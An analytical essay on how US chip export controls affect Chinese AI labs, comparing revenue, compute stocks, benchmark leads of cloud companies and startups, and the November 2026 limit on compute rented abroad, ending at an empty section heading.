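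Chinese companies lose revenue if they turn customers away, but the tenfold revenue gap between American and Chinese companies is a poor measure of the chip shortage because Chinese companies also charge less. Chinese models cost an estimated $0.04 to $0.50 per task, compared with $2 to $4 for Claude models, according to Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). A Claude task therefore brings in between four and 100 times as much as a Chinese one, so Chinese companies could handle as many tasks as the American ones and still earn a tenth as much.

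Figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, also suggest that price explains much of the gap. Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026) reports that Chinese models process 46 per cent of the tokens there and American ones 36 per cent. Anthropic processes 15 per cent of the tokens but receives more than half of the spending. Developers who use OpenRouter are probably unusually sensitive to price, though, and American customers of Chinese models often run them on American chips.

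The shortage didn't stop Z.ai from growing either. 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), which summarizes Rhodium's report, says Z.ai's annualized revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August. Z.ai was limiting subscriptions for most of that time.

### Open weights and other companies' chips

A company without enough chips to serve its customers would normally raise its prices, but labs that publish their models' weights can't raise them as much, because other companies can run the same model more cheaply. Mint suggested that the chip shortage helps explain why Chinese labs publish their weights. If DeepSeek can't buy enough Nvidia chips, an American hosting company can buy them and run DeepSeek's model, so people can still use it.

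Outside hosts supply much of the capacity for serving Chinese labs' open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that only about 8 per cent of customer spending on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek. On one day in September 2026, outside services handled about 75 per cent of the GLM-5 traffic on OpenRouter, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate*. These figures don't show that Chinese labs published their weights to gain this capacity.

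Z.ai's experience with a smaller model, GLM 5.3 Flash, suggests that it had other reasons. On 26 August, Z.ai put the model on OpenRouter at half price and published the weights. Within a day, 12 other companies were offering it, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens fell from 88 to 22 per cent, while total use grew by only 17 per cent, so the newcomers mostly took customers Z.ai already had. If Z.ai had been turning away many customers, total use should have grown much more.

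Moonshot is trying to earn money when other companies run its Kimi K3 model on chips that Moonshot could not buy itself. It published K3's weights on 27 July, eight days after it stopped selling subscriptions, though it had presented K3 as an open model at launch. The licence requires companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot is seeking up to 30 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting K3.

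There are several other explanations for why Chinese labs release open weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) gives government support a substantial role, though not the only one. An analyst quoted by Egypt Independent calls open release something of an industry consensus in China, and the article adds that it cuts costs and makes companies less vulnerable to geopolitical trouble. Alibaba has released more than 400 open Qwen models even though it owns a large cloud, and its chief executive says that open models increase demand for cloud services. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) leaves open whether Chinese labs prefer open models for strategic reasons or out of necessity.

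A lab that can't serve all its potential customers probably loses fewer sales by releasing its model openly. The shortage doesn't explain why a company with plenty of serving capacity, such as Alibaba, also releases open models.

### Fewer chips for research

At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said OpenAI puts a massive amount of computing power into next-generation research. At Alibaba, he said, "just meeting delivery demands consumes most of our resources," according to Mint. He gave no figures, and as head of a research team he had reason to emphasize the shortage. But the remark is evidence that serving users can limit research even at a company with one of China's largest stocks of AI chips.

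If a lab can't get more chips, a moderate rise in use can sharply cut the number it has left for research. Suppose, as an invented example, that a lab has 10,000 chips and uses 6,000 of them to serve users. If demand rises by half and the lab meets all of it, serving takes 9,000 chips and the number left for research falls by three-quarters, from 4,000 to 1,000.

Losing the H20 probably made the shortage worse. A company with enough H20s could serve its users on them and keep its H800s for training. Once it could no longer buy H20s, it had to meet new demand by using domestic chips, renting more chips, or moving stronger chips out of research. H20s are also useful for reinforcement learning, because generating a model's attempts at problems is the same kind of work as answering users.

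DeepSeek made the opposite choice to Alibaba. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek uses more than 70 per cent of its computing power for training and leaves most of the serving of its models to others. This protects its research but reduces its revenue.

The lost revenue has not yet limited Chinese research much, because investors have made up for it. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, roughly 20 times what they raised in all of 2025. Rhodium's Logan Wright warned that this leaves the labs dependent on a favourable stock market. In a weaker market, the gap in income between Chinese and US labs would matter more. Z.ai's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, was about 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with about 65 per cent at Anthropic. At August's rate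 of revenue, those margins would leave Z.ai about $0.4 billion a year for research and other costs, and Anthropic about $42 billion.

In April 2026, however, Nick Corvino, who made ChinaTalk's demand estimate, thought China might have plenty of chips for serving users but too few good ones for training. Even with enough serving chips nationally, a company like Moonshot could run out of capacity while another company's chips sat idle. The limits at Z.ai and Moonshot make a general surplus of serving chips hard to believe for most of 2026, but they don't show that training chips were plentiful.

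### What test scores leave out

Running a benchmark takes very little computing power. A thousand test tasks at 100,000 tokens each come to 100 million tokens, less than a millionth of what China used in a single day in March 2026. A lab can nearly always find enough chips to run a benchmark, so its model can score well even if the lab can't offer it to many people. Kimi K2 would have earned the same scores however slowly it answered. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind the American frontier when it came out, and three days later Moonshot closed its subscriptions.

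The frontier lag measures how good a country's best model is, not how much work its companies can do with it. By Epoch AI's count, the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. If Chinese and American models were equally good and equally efficient, companies could use that computing power to run about seven copies of the American model for every copy of the Chinese one. The real ratio could be smaller, because the count undervalues the H20 and leaves out rented chips.

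## Large cloud companies compared with startups

The cloud companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy far more chips than the startups DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. All seven face the same American rules and Chinese laws and work in the same language, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between China and the United States. If chips alone decided model quality, one of the three cloud companies would always have had China's best model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Alibaba has led for about a quarter of the time since mid-2023, or about half on the most generous reading. Tencent has never led, and the index leaves out ByteDance's models.

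### What the cloud companies own and rent

None of the three companies publishes a count of its chips. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, according to a Financial Times report that December. If all of them were H20s, each order would equal about 34,000 H100s in processing speed and about 275,000 in memory speed. Those purchases helped much more with serving users than with training models.

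The large companies' stronger chips are mostly abroad. Besides ByteDance's Oracle cluster in Johor, ChinaTalk lists projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. Tencent's rented B200s in Japan provide about 37,500 H100-equivalents of computing power, more than its whole 2024 order if that order was all H20s.

Alibaba also designs chips, through its subsidiary T-Head, but some of T-Head's 70,500 H100e may be in other companies' data centers.

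Spending shows the difference in scale better than chip counts do. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion yuan in 2026, a little over half of it on AI chips.

### What the startups own and rent

The best-known dispute about a Chinese company's chips concerns DeepSeek. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. A few days later SemiAnalysis also estimated a total of about 50,000 Nvidia chips, but made up of about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and, by subtraction, some 30,000 H20s. Wang's figure equals 50,000 H100e and SemiAnalysis's about 24,500, or 28,000 with the 10,000 older A100s. SemiAnalysis added that DeepSeek shared the chips with the hedge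 fund High-Flyer.

Both estimates are consistent with the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported for V3, because that figure covers only one training run. Outsiders can't check the totals, and DeepSeek has not published its own. The 160,000 Ascend 950DTs it plans to add would provide about 80,000 H100 equivalents, several times what it had in early 2025, but they are meant for serving users.

Two of the startups had to disclose their costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu (Z.ai) reported spending about 2.2 billion yuan on research in 2024, roughly 70 per cent of it on computing services. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own costs, the computing share would pay for about 12,000 H800s running around the clock for a year. MiniMax reported research spending of about $180 million in the first nine months of 2025. Even if all of it had gone on computing, it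 would have paid for fewer than 14,000 H800s over those months at the same price.

Moonshot has published less. It reportedly leases 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba. These would be equivalent to 3,000 H100s if they were H20s and 50,000 H100s if they were B200s.

| Company | Type | Best-documented computing power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Cloud company | Nvidia chips ordered in 2024 | At least 34,000 |
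| Tencent | Cloud company | Nvidia chips ordered in 2024, and B200s rented in Japan | At least 72,000 |
| Alibaba | Cloud company | T-Head chips, including any sold to others | Up to 70,500 |
| DeepSeek | Startup | Nvidia chips in January 2025 | 24,500 to 50,000 |
| Moonshot | Startup | Nvidia chips leased from Alibaba in 2026 | 3,000 to 50,000 |
| Z.ai | Startup | Rented computing power in 2024 | About 12,000 |
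| MiniMax | Startup | Rented computing power in 2025 | Under 14,000 |

The cloud companies' figures leave out most of what they have, including Alibaba's Nvidia chips and ByteDance's clusters in Malaysia. The startups' figures are probably more complete for their dates, so the real gap is much wider than the table shows.

### Which company had China's best model

The table shows the highest-scoring Chinese model on the ECI from June 2023 to mid-August 2026. Scores up to May 2024 come from an edition Epoch AI published around the end of 2025. Later scores come from its June 2026 edition, except the one for Kimi K3, which was released after that edition. Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale for each edition, so some scores differ by a fraction of a point from the August scores used earlier to measure the frontier lag.

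| Lead began | Model | Company | Type | ECI | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2023 | Baichuan-7B | Baichuan | Startup | 85.6 | 97 |
| 6 September 2023 | Baichuan 2-13B | Baichuan | Startup | 100.2 | 22 |
| 28 September 2023 | Qwen-14B | Alibaba | Cloud company | 111.8 | 35 |
| 2 November 2023 | Yi-34B | 01.AI | Startup | 117.3 | 187 |
| 7 May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | Startup | 125.5 | 135 |
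| 19 September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | Cloud company | 129.1 | 98 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | Startup | 133.0 | 25 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Startup | 139.7 | 128 |
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (update) | DeepSeek | Startup | 142.0 | 58 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | Cloud company | 145.0 | 104 |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | Startup | 146.1 | 25 |
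| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Startup | 146.6 | 57 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | Startup | 148.4 | 63 |
| 31 March 2026 | Qwen3.6 Plus | Alibaba | Cloud company | 149.4 | 7 |
| 7 April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | Startup | 150.7 | 13 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | Startup | 151.4 | 29 |
| 19 May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | Cloud company | 153.2 | 58 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Startup | 157.3 | 30 |

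Alibaba led for 302 of the 1,171 days, or 26 per cent, and startups led for the rest. But several of the startups' leads are too small to trust. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Kimi K2 Thinking by 0.6 points, while Epoch AI's 90 per cent ranges are typically eight or nine points wide. The order can also change between editions. In the edition from the end of 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was ahead of both models, so Alibaba would have led without a break from July 2025 to late January 2026. In the May 2026 edition, an Alibaba model led until DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December.

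Three other periods are doubtful. In June 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was effectively tied with DeepSeek-V2, only 0.2 points behind. Alibaba's April 2025 model was level with DeepSeek-R1. The index has no score for Qwen1.5-72B, which Alibaba released in February 2024 and which may well have been better than Yi-34B. Giving Alibaba every doubtful period adds 308 days and raises its share to 52 per cent, but startups with much less computing power would still have led for nearly half the time.

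Since late December 2024, the lead has passed between Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Alibaba has led for 28 per cent of that time, slightly more than the 25 per cent expected if each company had been equally likely to lead on any given day. Its larger stock of chips has brought no visible advantage on this measure.

Artificial Analysis's index also ranked a startup ahead. Kimi K3 was ahead of Qwen3.7-Max in July 2026, as scaling01 noted, and a Kimi model was the top Chinese model in late November.

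### How much computing power the best models took

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute help explain how the startups kept up.

| Model | Type of company | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Startup | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 140.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Cloud company | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Cloud company | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 144.2 |
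| Kimi K2 Thinking | Startup | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Startup | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | Startup | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 143.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Startup | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Startup | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 149.7 |

The cloud company's models took about as much compute as the startups', except for Qwen3-Max, whose extra compute seems to have helped little. The closest comparison is with the first Kimi K2, because neither model was trained to reason at length before answering. Qwen3-Max took five times as much compute and scored 3.8 points higher, but it also came out about two months later. At the American frontier's pace of 14 points a year, scores rise by over two points in two months. Epoch AI labels the compute figure for Qwen3-Max speculative and gives the model's score a range of 140.5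 to 159.8, so the true benefit of the extra compute could be much larger.

All of these runs were small enough for a startup. At the speed DeepSeek reached with V3, training V4 Pro would take about 5,500 H800s for two months, and training Qwen3-Max would take about 8,500. If Moonshot's 20,000 leased chips are comparable to H800s, it could do either run on fewer than half of them. A cloud company's extra chips would make a bigger difference to runs as large as those American labs have tried. At the same speed, a run with the 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI attributes to GPT-5 would take 25,000 H800s for three months, which is roughly DeepSeek's whole stock according to SemiAnalysis. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI attributes to xAI's Grok 4 would need about 190,000 for the same period.

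A bigger training run doesn't guarantee a better model. By Epoch AI's speculative estimates, Grok 4 used over seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored 147.1 to GPT-5's 150. In another article, Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro was similarly inefficient for its size.

### Why more chips haven't meant a steady lead

Cloud companies also need their chips for recommendations, advertising and cloud customers. Epoch AI counts cloud services and advertising among the main ways Chinese companies earn money from AI. DeepSeek is thought to use over 70 per cent of its computing power for training. A company with three times as many chips would have fewer available for training than DeepSeek if it used more than 77 per cent of them for other work. Justin Lin's remark that meeting delivery demands took most of Alibaba's resources suggests that this is possible, but none of the three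 companies publishes how it divides its chips between training and other work.

Some of the chips, such as H20s and T-Head chips, also add to a company's total without helping much with a large training run. This and the competing uses give good reason to think that the cloud companies' advantage in training is much smaller than their advantage in chips. They don't explain why Alibaba regained the lead in May 2026, when demand for serving was higher than ever.

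Missing scores probably make the cloud companies look worse than they are. The ECI doesn't include ByteDance's models, but in March 2026, when Kimi K2.5 led the index, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 was the top Chinese model on Arena. If the ECI included ByteDance's models, the cloud companies might have a larger share of the lead. Private weights alone don't keep a model off the index, since Epoch AI scored two closed models, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max, through Alibaba's paid service.

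Talent is harder to measure. According to Epoch AI's article, labs with more computing power can usually also pay researchers more. The article gives junior researchers' pay as $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. By that logic, ByteDance and Alibaba should also be able to outbid Chinese startups for researchers, so if the startups have better ones, something other than money must attract them.

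Tencent had plenty of chips for years without producing a leading model. In December 2025 it made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist, and about four months later it previewed a model called Hy3. A contributor quoted in Zhihu Frontier's *From DeepSeek V4 to Kimi K2.6* wrote that "even Tencent has caught up quickly". If that is right, poor research or management had probably held Tencent back more than a lack of chips. But this is one person's opinion of a preview, and by then Tencent could also learn from the methods DeepSeek and others had published.

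The startups may also concentrate their effort better. Between February and May 2026, Alibaba released at least six models that Epoch AI scored, in several sizes, and two of them were among the period's record-holders. Moonshot also had two record-holders, from only three models released between January and June. Alibaba's smaller models serve cloud customers who want low-cost answers, so releasing them may be good business even if it does not raise the best score.

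Some of the chips that startups use belong to the cloud companies. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36 per cent of Moonshot, and it reportedly now leases Moonshot its chips. Moonshot may have used Alibaba's hardware to build Kimi K3, which overtook Alibaba's own Qwen3.7-Max. Counting those chips as Alibaba's overstates the computing power its Qwen team could use and understates what Moonshot could use.

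### What seven companies can show

The comparison is good evidence against the simplest claim, that the Chinese company with the most chips will have the best model. It is much weaker evidence of how valuable chips are, because with so few companies, one exceptional team can change the result. DeepSeek alone accounts for 45 per cent of the days since late December 2024.

Choosing today's best-known startups also favours the startups, because it leaves out those that fell behind. Baichuan and 01.AI had China's top-scoring model for most of the first year in the table, but neither has led since. Many other Chinese companies stopped training new models in 2024. A fair comparison would include all of these companies, which would make the average startup look far worse than the four still competing. China's three largest cloud companies would have been an obvious choice even in 2023, so choosing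 them doesn't create the same bias.

The companies also learn from one another. Moonshot, for example, used DeepSeek's latent attention in Kimi K2. One lab's experimental findings soon help the others, which narrows the gaps that unequal access to chips would otherwise cause.

Above all, comparing companies under the same rules can't measure how much the rules slowed all of them. If the controls had delayed every Chinese lab by six months, the labs would rank the same as without the controls, and a comparison within China would find no effect. The comparison can show whether going from perhaps 20,000 H100e to several times that many helps a lab reach the front in China. So far the extra computing power has helped little, at a time when the best Chinese models took under 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

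### Stockpiles in late 2026

The shortage that worsened in November 2026 will make the gap in chip access between large companies and startups matter more. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips and are first in line for the best domestic ones. It expects much greater difficulty for DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which are unprofitable and must keep releasing new models to raise money. Ivan Su of the financial firm Morningstar calls stalling "an existential risk" for companies without another business to support them. A Shanghai investor warned that engineers may leave for companies with more computing power, which would take away one of the startups' possible advantages.

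The stockpiles only soften the shortage. Tencent expects slower training, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Alibaba will train more of its Qwen models on T-Head chips. That will test the chips on large training runs, and DeepSeek's difficulties with Huawei's chips suggest that the change could be slow.

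The startups' exposure also varies. DeepSeek owns many of its chips and was still training models in China in late 2025, so it is less exposed than a lab that rents nearly all of its chips. Moonshot depends partly on Alibaba for chips. Alibaba has a financial interest in Moonshot's success but now also has a reason to want those chips back.

Comparing large cloud companies with startups should eventually provide a better test of how much chips matter than the record since 2023, because the shortage has hit the two groups unequally and fairly suddenly. If chips matter as much as American policymakers assume, the cloud companies should pull ahead of the startups during 2027. Early releases will be weak evidence, since labs trained them before the shortage worsened. A cloud lead would also be hard to interpret if investors abandoned the startups at the same time, because a lab that runs out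 of money stops training even if it could still rent chips.

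## The November 2026 limit on computing rented abroad

Until November 2026, the American rules mostly stopped Chinese companies from bringing the best chips into China. They now also limit how much computing power those companies can rent abroad, which had supplied between a fifth and a third of their total. This change is a more useful experiment than the earlier ones because it affects some Chinese labs more than others, and because people at several labs have already predicted its effects. Those predictions can be compared with the models released in 2027.

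### What the rule covers

The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure that the 2022 rule applied to single chips. According to National Law Review, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center needs a licence if they know the data center gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China access to more than that. An H100 has about 15,800 points, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 B200s.

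The limit allows enough computing for experiments and for serving many users, but too little to train a leading model quickly. On 760 chips, DeepSeek V3's official run would have taken about five months, and V4 Pro's pre-training would take about 14 months at the same speed. Tencent's rental of 15,000 B200s in Japan is about 50 times the limit.

A lab can't get around the limit by splitting a large run between neighbouring sites, because the rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that share resources and balance work over a network as a single whole. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad says in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that it is unsettled whether the 12-million-point limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data center's Chinese customers together. If the limit is shared, eight startups renting 100 H100s each would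 exceed it.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a data center also needs a licence if its customer is a third-country firm that trains models for a Chinese company. But the rule exempts computing power used only to recommend products or content, so companies such as ByteDance could run recommendations abroad and keep more of their chips in China for training. AnJie Broad points out that the rule doesn't cover chips below the American performance limits, so Chinese companies can still rent these weaker chips, which are more useful for serving users than for training.

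The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and also applies to chips already installed. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. In guidance of 1 December, the Bureau gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and said it would judge each application individually, VOA reports. AnJie Broad stresses that operators must have the licence by that date, not just have applied for it. The rule's effect depends heavily on how many licences the Bureau grants, which nobody yet knows.

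Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. American companies with data centers there are exempt if they report shipments monthly, but they still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. Shipments already in transit could continue under the old rules if they arrived by 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia was more cautious and told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Business Times.

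Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department took a milder step, saying it would enforce licence requirements for chips going to Chinese-owned companies outside China. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, this did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had.

The Bureau also claims that some older rentals were never legal. Its October 2023 rule restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China. The Bureau now says this always covered chips in a foreign data center if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The Bureau had said in earlier guidance that renting out computing power was not an export, and Morrison Foerster calls the new claims contestable. Even so, the claims give an operator with one large Chinese customer a reason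 to end the contract early rather than draw attention to it by applying for a licence.

### What the labs expect

| Company | Prediction | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 comes out in the first quarter of 2027 or later, instead of by the end of 2026 | One unnamed person |
| Moonshot | Major releases come 12 months or more apart, instead of six, if it loses all its computing power abroad | One unnamed person |
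| Moonshot | Kimi K4 comes out around the middle of 2027 | The same unnamed person |
| Tencent | Training of the Hunyuan models slows and updates come later | Martin Lau, president |
| Alibaba | Its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, and it trains more Qwen models on its own chips | Eddie Wu, chief executive |

The first three predictions come from the Reuters story in The Business Times, and the last two from Hindustan Times' account of what the executives said. Only anonymous sources gave dates for their predictions. Lau and Wu had little reason to invent bad news for investors, but their statements are too vague for later releases to prove wrong.

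Moonshot's prediction is the most useful because it is specific. The company released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. On the same schedule K4 would come out in January 2027, so a release in the middle of 2027 would be about five or six months late. The source said that computing power available in China could not make up for what Moonshot would lose. But the six-month schedule is based on only two intervals, and the source might want to lower expectations or show that the rule is doing damage.

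Z.ai's delay probably has two causes, the rule and the defenses against distillation, which had reportedly slowed GLM-5.5 before the rule appeared. The model also has four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4, and a training run that large can fall behind schedule for other reasons.

Outside the labs, opinion in China about the coming year is gloomy. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, as saying that the rule and the distillation defenses together amount to a "total lockdown" in the short term. But Jia Zijian, founder of an education technology company, expects little effect on companies that build products on existing models, because few of them train their own.

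### A test for 2027

If computing power matters a lot, labs that depend on chips rented abroad should slow down more than labs that train on chips they own or on domestic chips. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centers, while other Chinese developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips.

| Company | Dependence on chips rented abroad | Result in 2027 that would suggest computing power matters a lot | Result that would suggest it matters less |
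|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | High: prefers providers abroad | K4 in mid-2027 or later, or a much smaller gain than K3's | K4 early in the year, with a gain like K3's |
| Alibaba | High, though it has stockpiled chips and makes its own | Qwen models improve clearly more slowly than before | Qwen models improve as fast as before |
| Z.ai | Unclear: works with Huawei, but a source expects the rule to delay it | Slows less than Moonshot | Slows as much as Moonshot |
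| DeepSeek | Low: owns many of its chips | Improves about as fast as before | Slows as much as Moonshot |

The labs were already improving at different speeds, so a fair comparison sets each lab's pace after the rule against its own pace before it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Moonshot's best model gained 11.2 points in the eight months between Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3, or about 16 points a year. DeepSeek gained 7.7 points in the 11 months between its updated R1 and V4 Pro, or about 8.5 a year. If, to take an invented example, Moonshot's pace fell to 8 points a year and DeepSeek's to 6.5, Moonshot would have lost eight points and DeepSeek two. If whatever slowed DeepSeek also took two points from Moonshot, the rule could explain Moonshot's other six.

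Six points would still be hard to tell from chance, because the uncertainty in a single model's score is usually larger. With four companies, one failed training run could also produce the expected pattern or hide it. Release dates alone are easy to misread, because a lab can keep to its schedule by improving an old model. In November, while GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model.

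If all four labs slowed by the same amount, the most likely cause would be something that affected them all, such as the defenses against distillation. If none slowed, computing power might matter little, or the labs might have lost very little of it. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many licences the Bureau granted and how much computing power the labs were still renting.

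Z.ai is a weak comparison because its own flagship model may also be late because of the rule. DeepSeek is a better one, but it is changing its hardware. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek is training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, although TechNode had reported that it planned to use its large new order of Huawei's Ascend chips for serving users. If DeepSeek does train on Ascend chips and slows down, the cause may be faults like those that stopped its R2 run, and Moonshot's delay would then look less exceptional than it was. Alibaba is also moving its Qwen training to its own chips, so it could slow down even with plenty of them.

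Alibaba and DeepSeek are the most informative pair to compare, because Alibaba should benefit more from money and stockpiles but be hurt more by the loss of rented chips. DeepSeek should gain on Alibaba during 2027 if dependence on rented chips matters most, and lose ground if money and stockpiles matter most. The two effects could also roughly cancel out, leaving the gap between the companies about the same.

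### What else is changing

Defenses against distillation are the most serious problem for the test, because the labs that rent the most computing abroad are also the ones Anthropic accuses of copying Claude the most. If Alibaba and Moonshot slow down in 2027, that could be because they lost rented chips or because they lost access to Claude's answers.

Which models come out late may help tell the two causes apart. If Kyle Chan of Brookings is right that the defenses mainly slow post-training and the rental limit mainly slows pre-training, then a six-month delay to K4 while updates to Moonshot's existing models arrived on time would point to the loss of computing power. This test is imperfect because post-training also uses chips for reinforcement learning, and flagship models go through post-training too.

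Stockpiles will reduce the effect, most of all for Alibaba. At any point in the year, Beijing could also let in more of the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If there are 600,000 of them, as Reuters' sources said, they would replace more than half of the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies were renting abroad.

Some companies will try to rent elsewhere. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told Hindustan Times that middlemen may be able to lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and Moonshot has stepped up its search in Europe. The rule is worldwide, so large rentals in any of these places need a licence. A new location helps only if the Bureau approves the deal, the rental stays under the limit or the middleman hides the real customer. The Bureau has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access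 To Advanced Chips* (2026) lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible penalties. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had introduced technology to track where its chips are. The Business Times and AnJie Broad both describe the rule as covering data centers outside the United States, so Chinese companies could seemingly still rent from one inside it, though an American cloud company might well refuse.

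The rule may not last in its present form either. The Bureau is taking comments on it until January. WilmerHale points out that the Bureau had supported a bill to extend its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the bill. Opponents could use that in court to argue that the Bureau lacked the authority to issue the rule.

Labs can also do some work earlier than planned. National Law Review calls the rule long-awaited, so some companies may have rented extra capacity before it appeared, and those with existing contracts may be able to use them until 17 February. A lab could finish pre-training a large model by then, do the rest of the work in China and release it in the spring. That model would be weak evidence of the rule's effect, and the long wait for the next one would make the slowdown look worse than it was. Measuring each lab's progress over the whole of 2027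 would avoid most of this distortion.

V3's pre-training took 54 days. A larger model trained on fewer chips would take longer, and it would then need further training and testing. The first flagship models that Chinese labs train entirely under the new limit will therefore probably not appear before the summer of 2027.

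## Why the chip controls are a confounded experiment

The models of 2027 may allow the first fairly clean comparison between Chinese labs. For now, anyone estimating how much scarce computing power slows AI progress has to use the record since October 2022. The chip controls have none of the three features that made the school bus example work: the school had arrival times from before the change, the bus stopped completely and without warning, and the river pupils had no influence on the hill pupils.

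The simplest estimate of the delay caused by the shortage of computing power is the whole frontier lag, about six or seven months on average. Some of the problems below make this estimate too high, and others make it too low.

### No record from before October 2022

The first chip limits took effect on 21 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six weeks later. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes the panic in China's technology industry when the two events coincided. Before then there was almost no gap between US and Chinese chatbots to measure. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek only in 2023, and the earliest Chinese record-holder on the Epoch Capabilities Index dates from June of that year.

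American labs must already have been ahead when the controls began in October 2022, because OpenAI had ChatGPT almost ready and finished training GPT-4 months before its release in March 2023. The controls didn't cause that early lead, so attributing China's whole lag to them overstates their effect. Without measurements of the gap from before the controls, nobody can say by how many months.

The late start also hides some of the controls' effect, because newcomers usually improve fast. Kumar and Sahu, in *From Chips to LLMs*, report that the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from over 30 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7 in March 2026, while the gap in chips grew. They take this as a sign that better hardware isn't producing better models. But in May 2023, seven months after the controls began, many Chinese labs had barely started. The gap would probably have shrunk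 without the controls too, and it might have shrunk faster if the labs could have bought any chip they wanted.

Hardware has a better baseline. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 and finds that the United States had about 75 per cent of their total performance and China 15 per cent. Such data could show how China's share changed after each rule. However, the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity and assigns each system to the country where it is located, so a cluster in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if ByteDance rents it. It also measures only hardware, not how good a country's models are.

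### Chips that kept arriving

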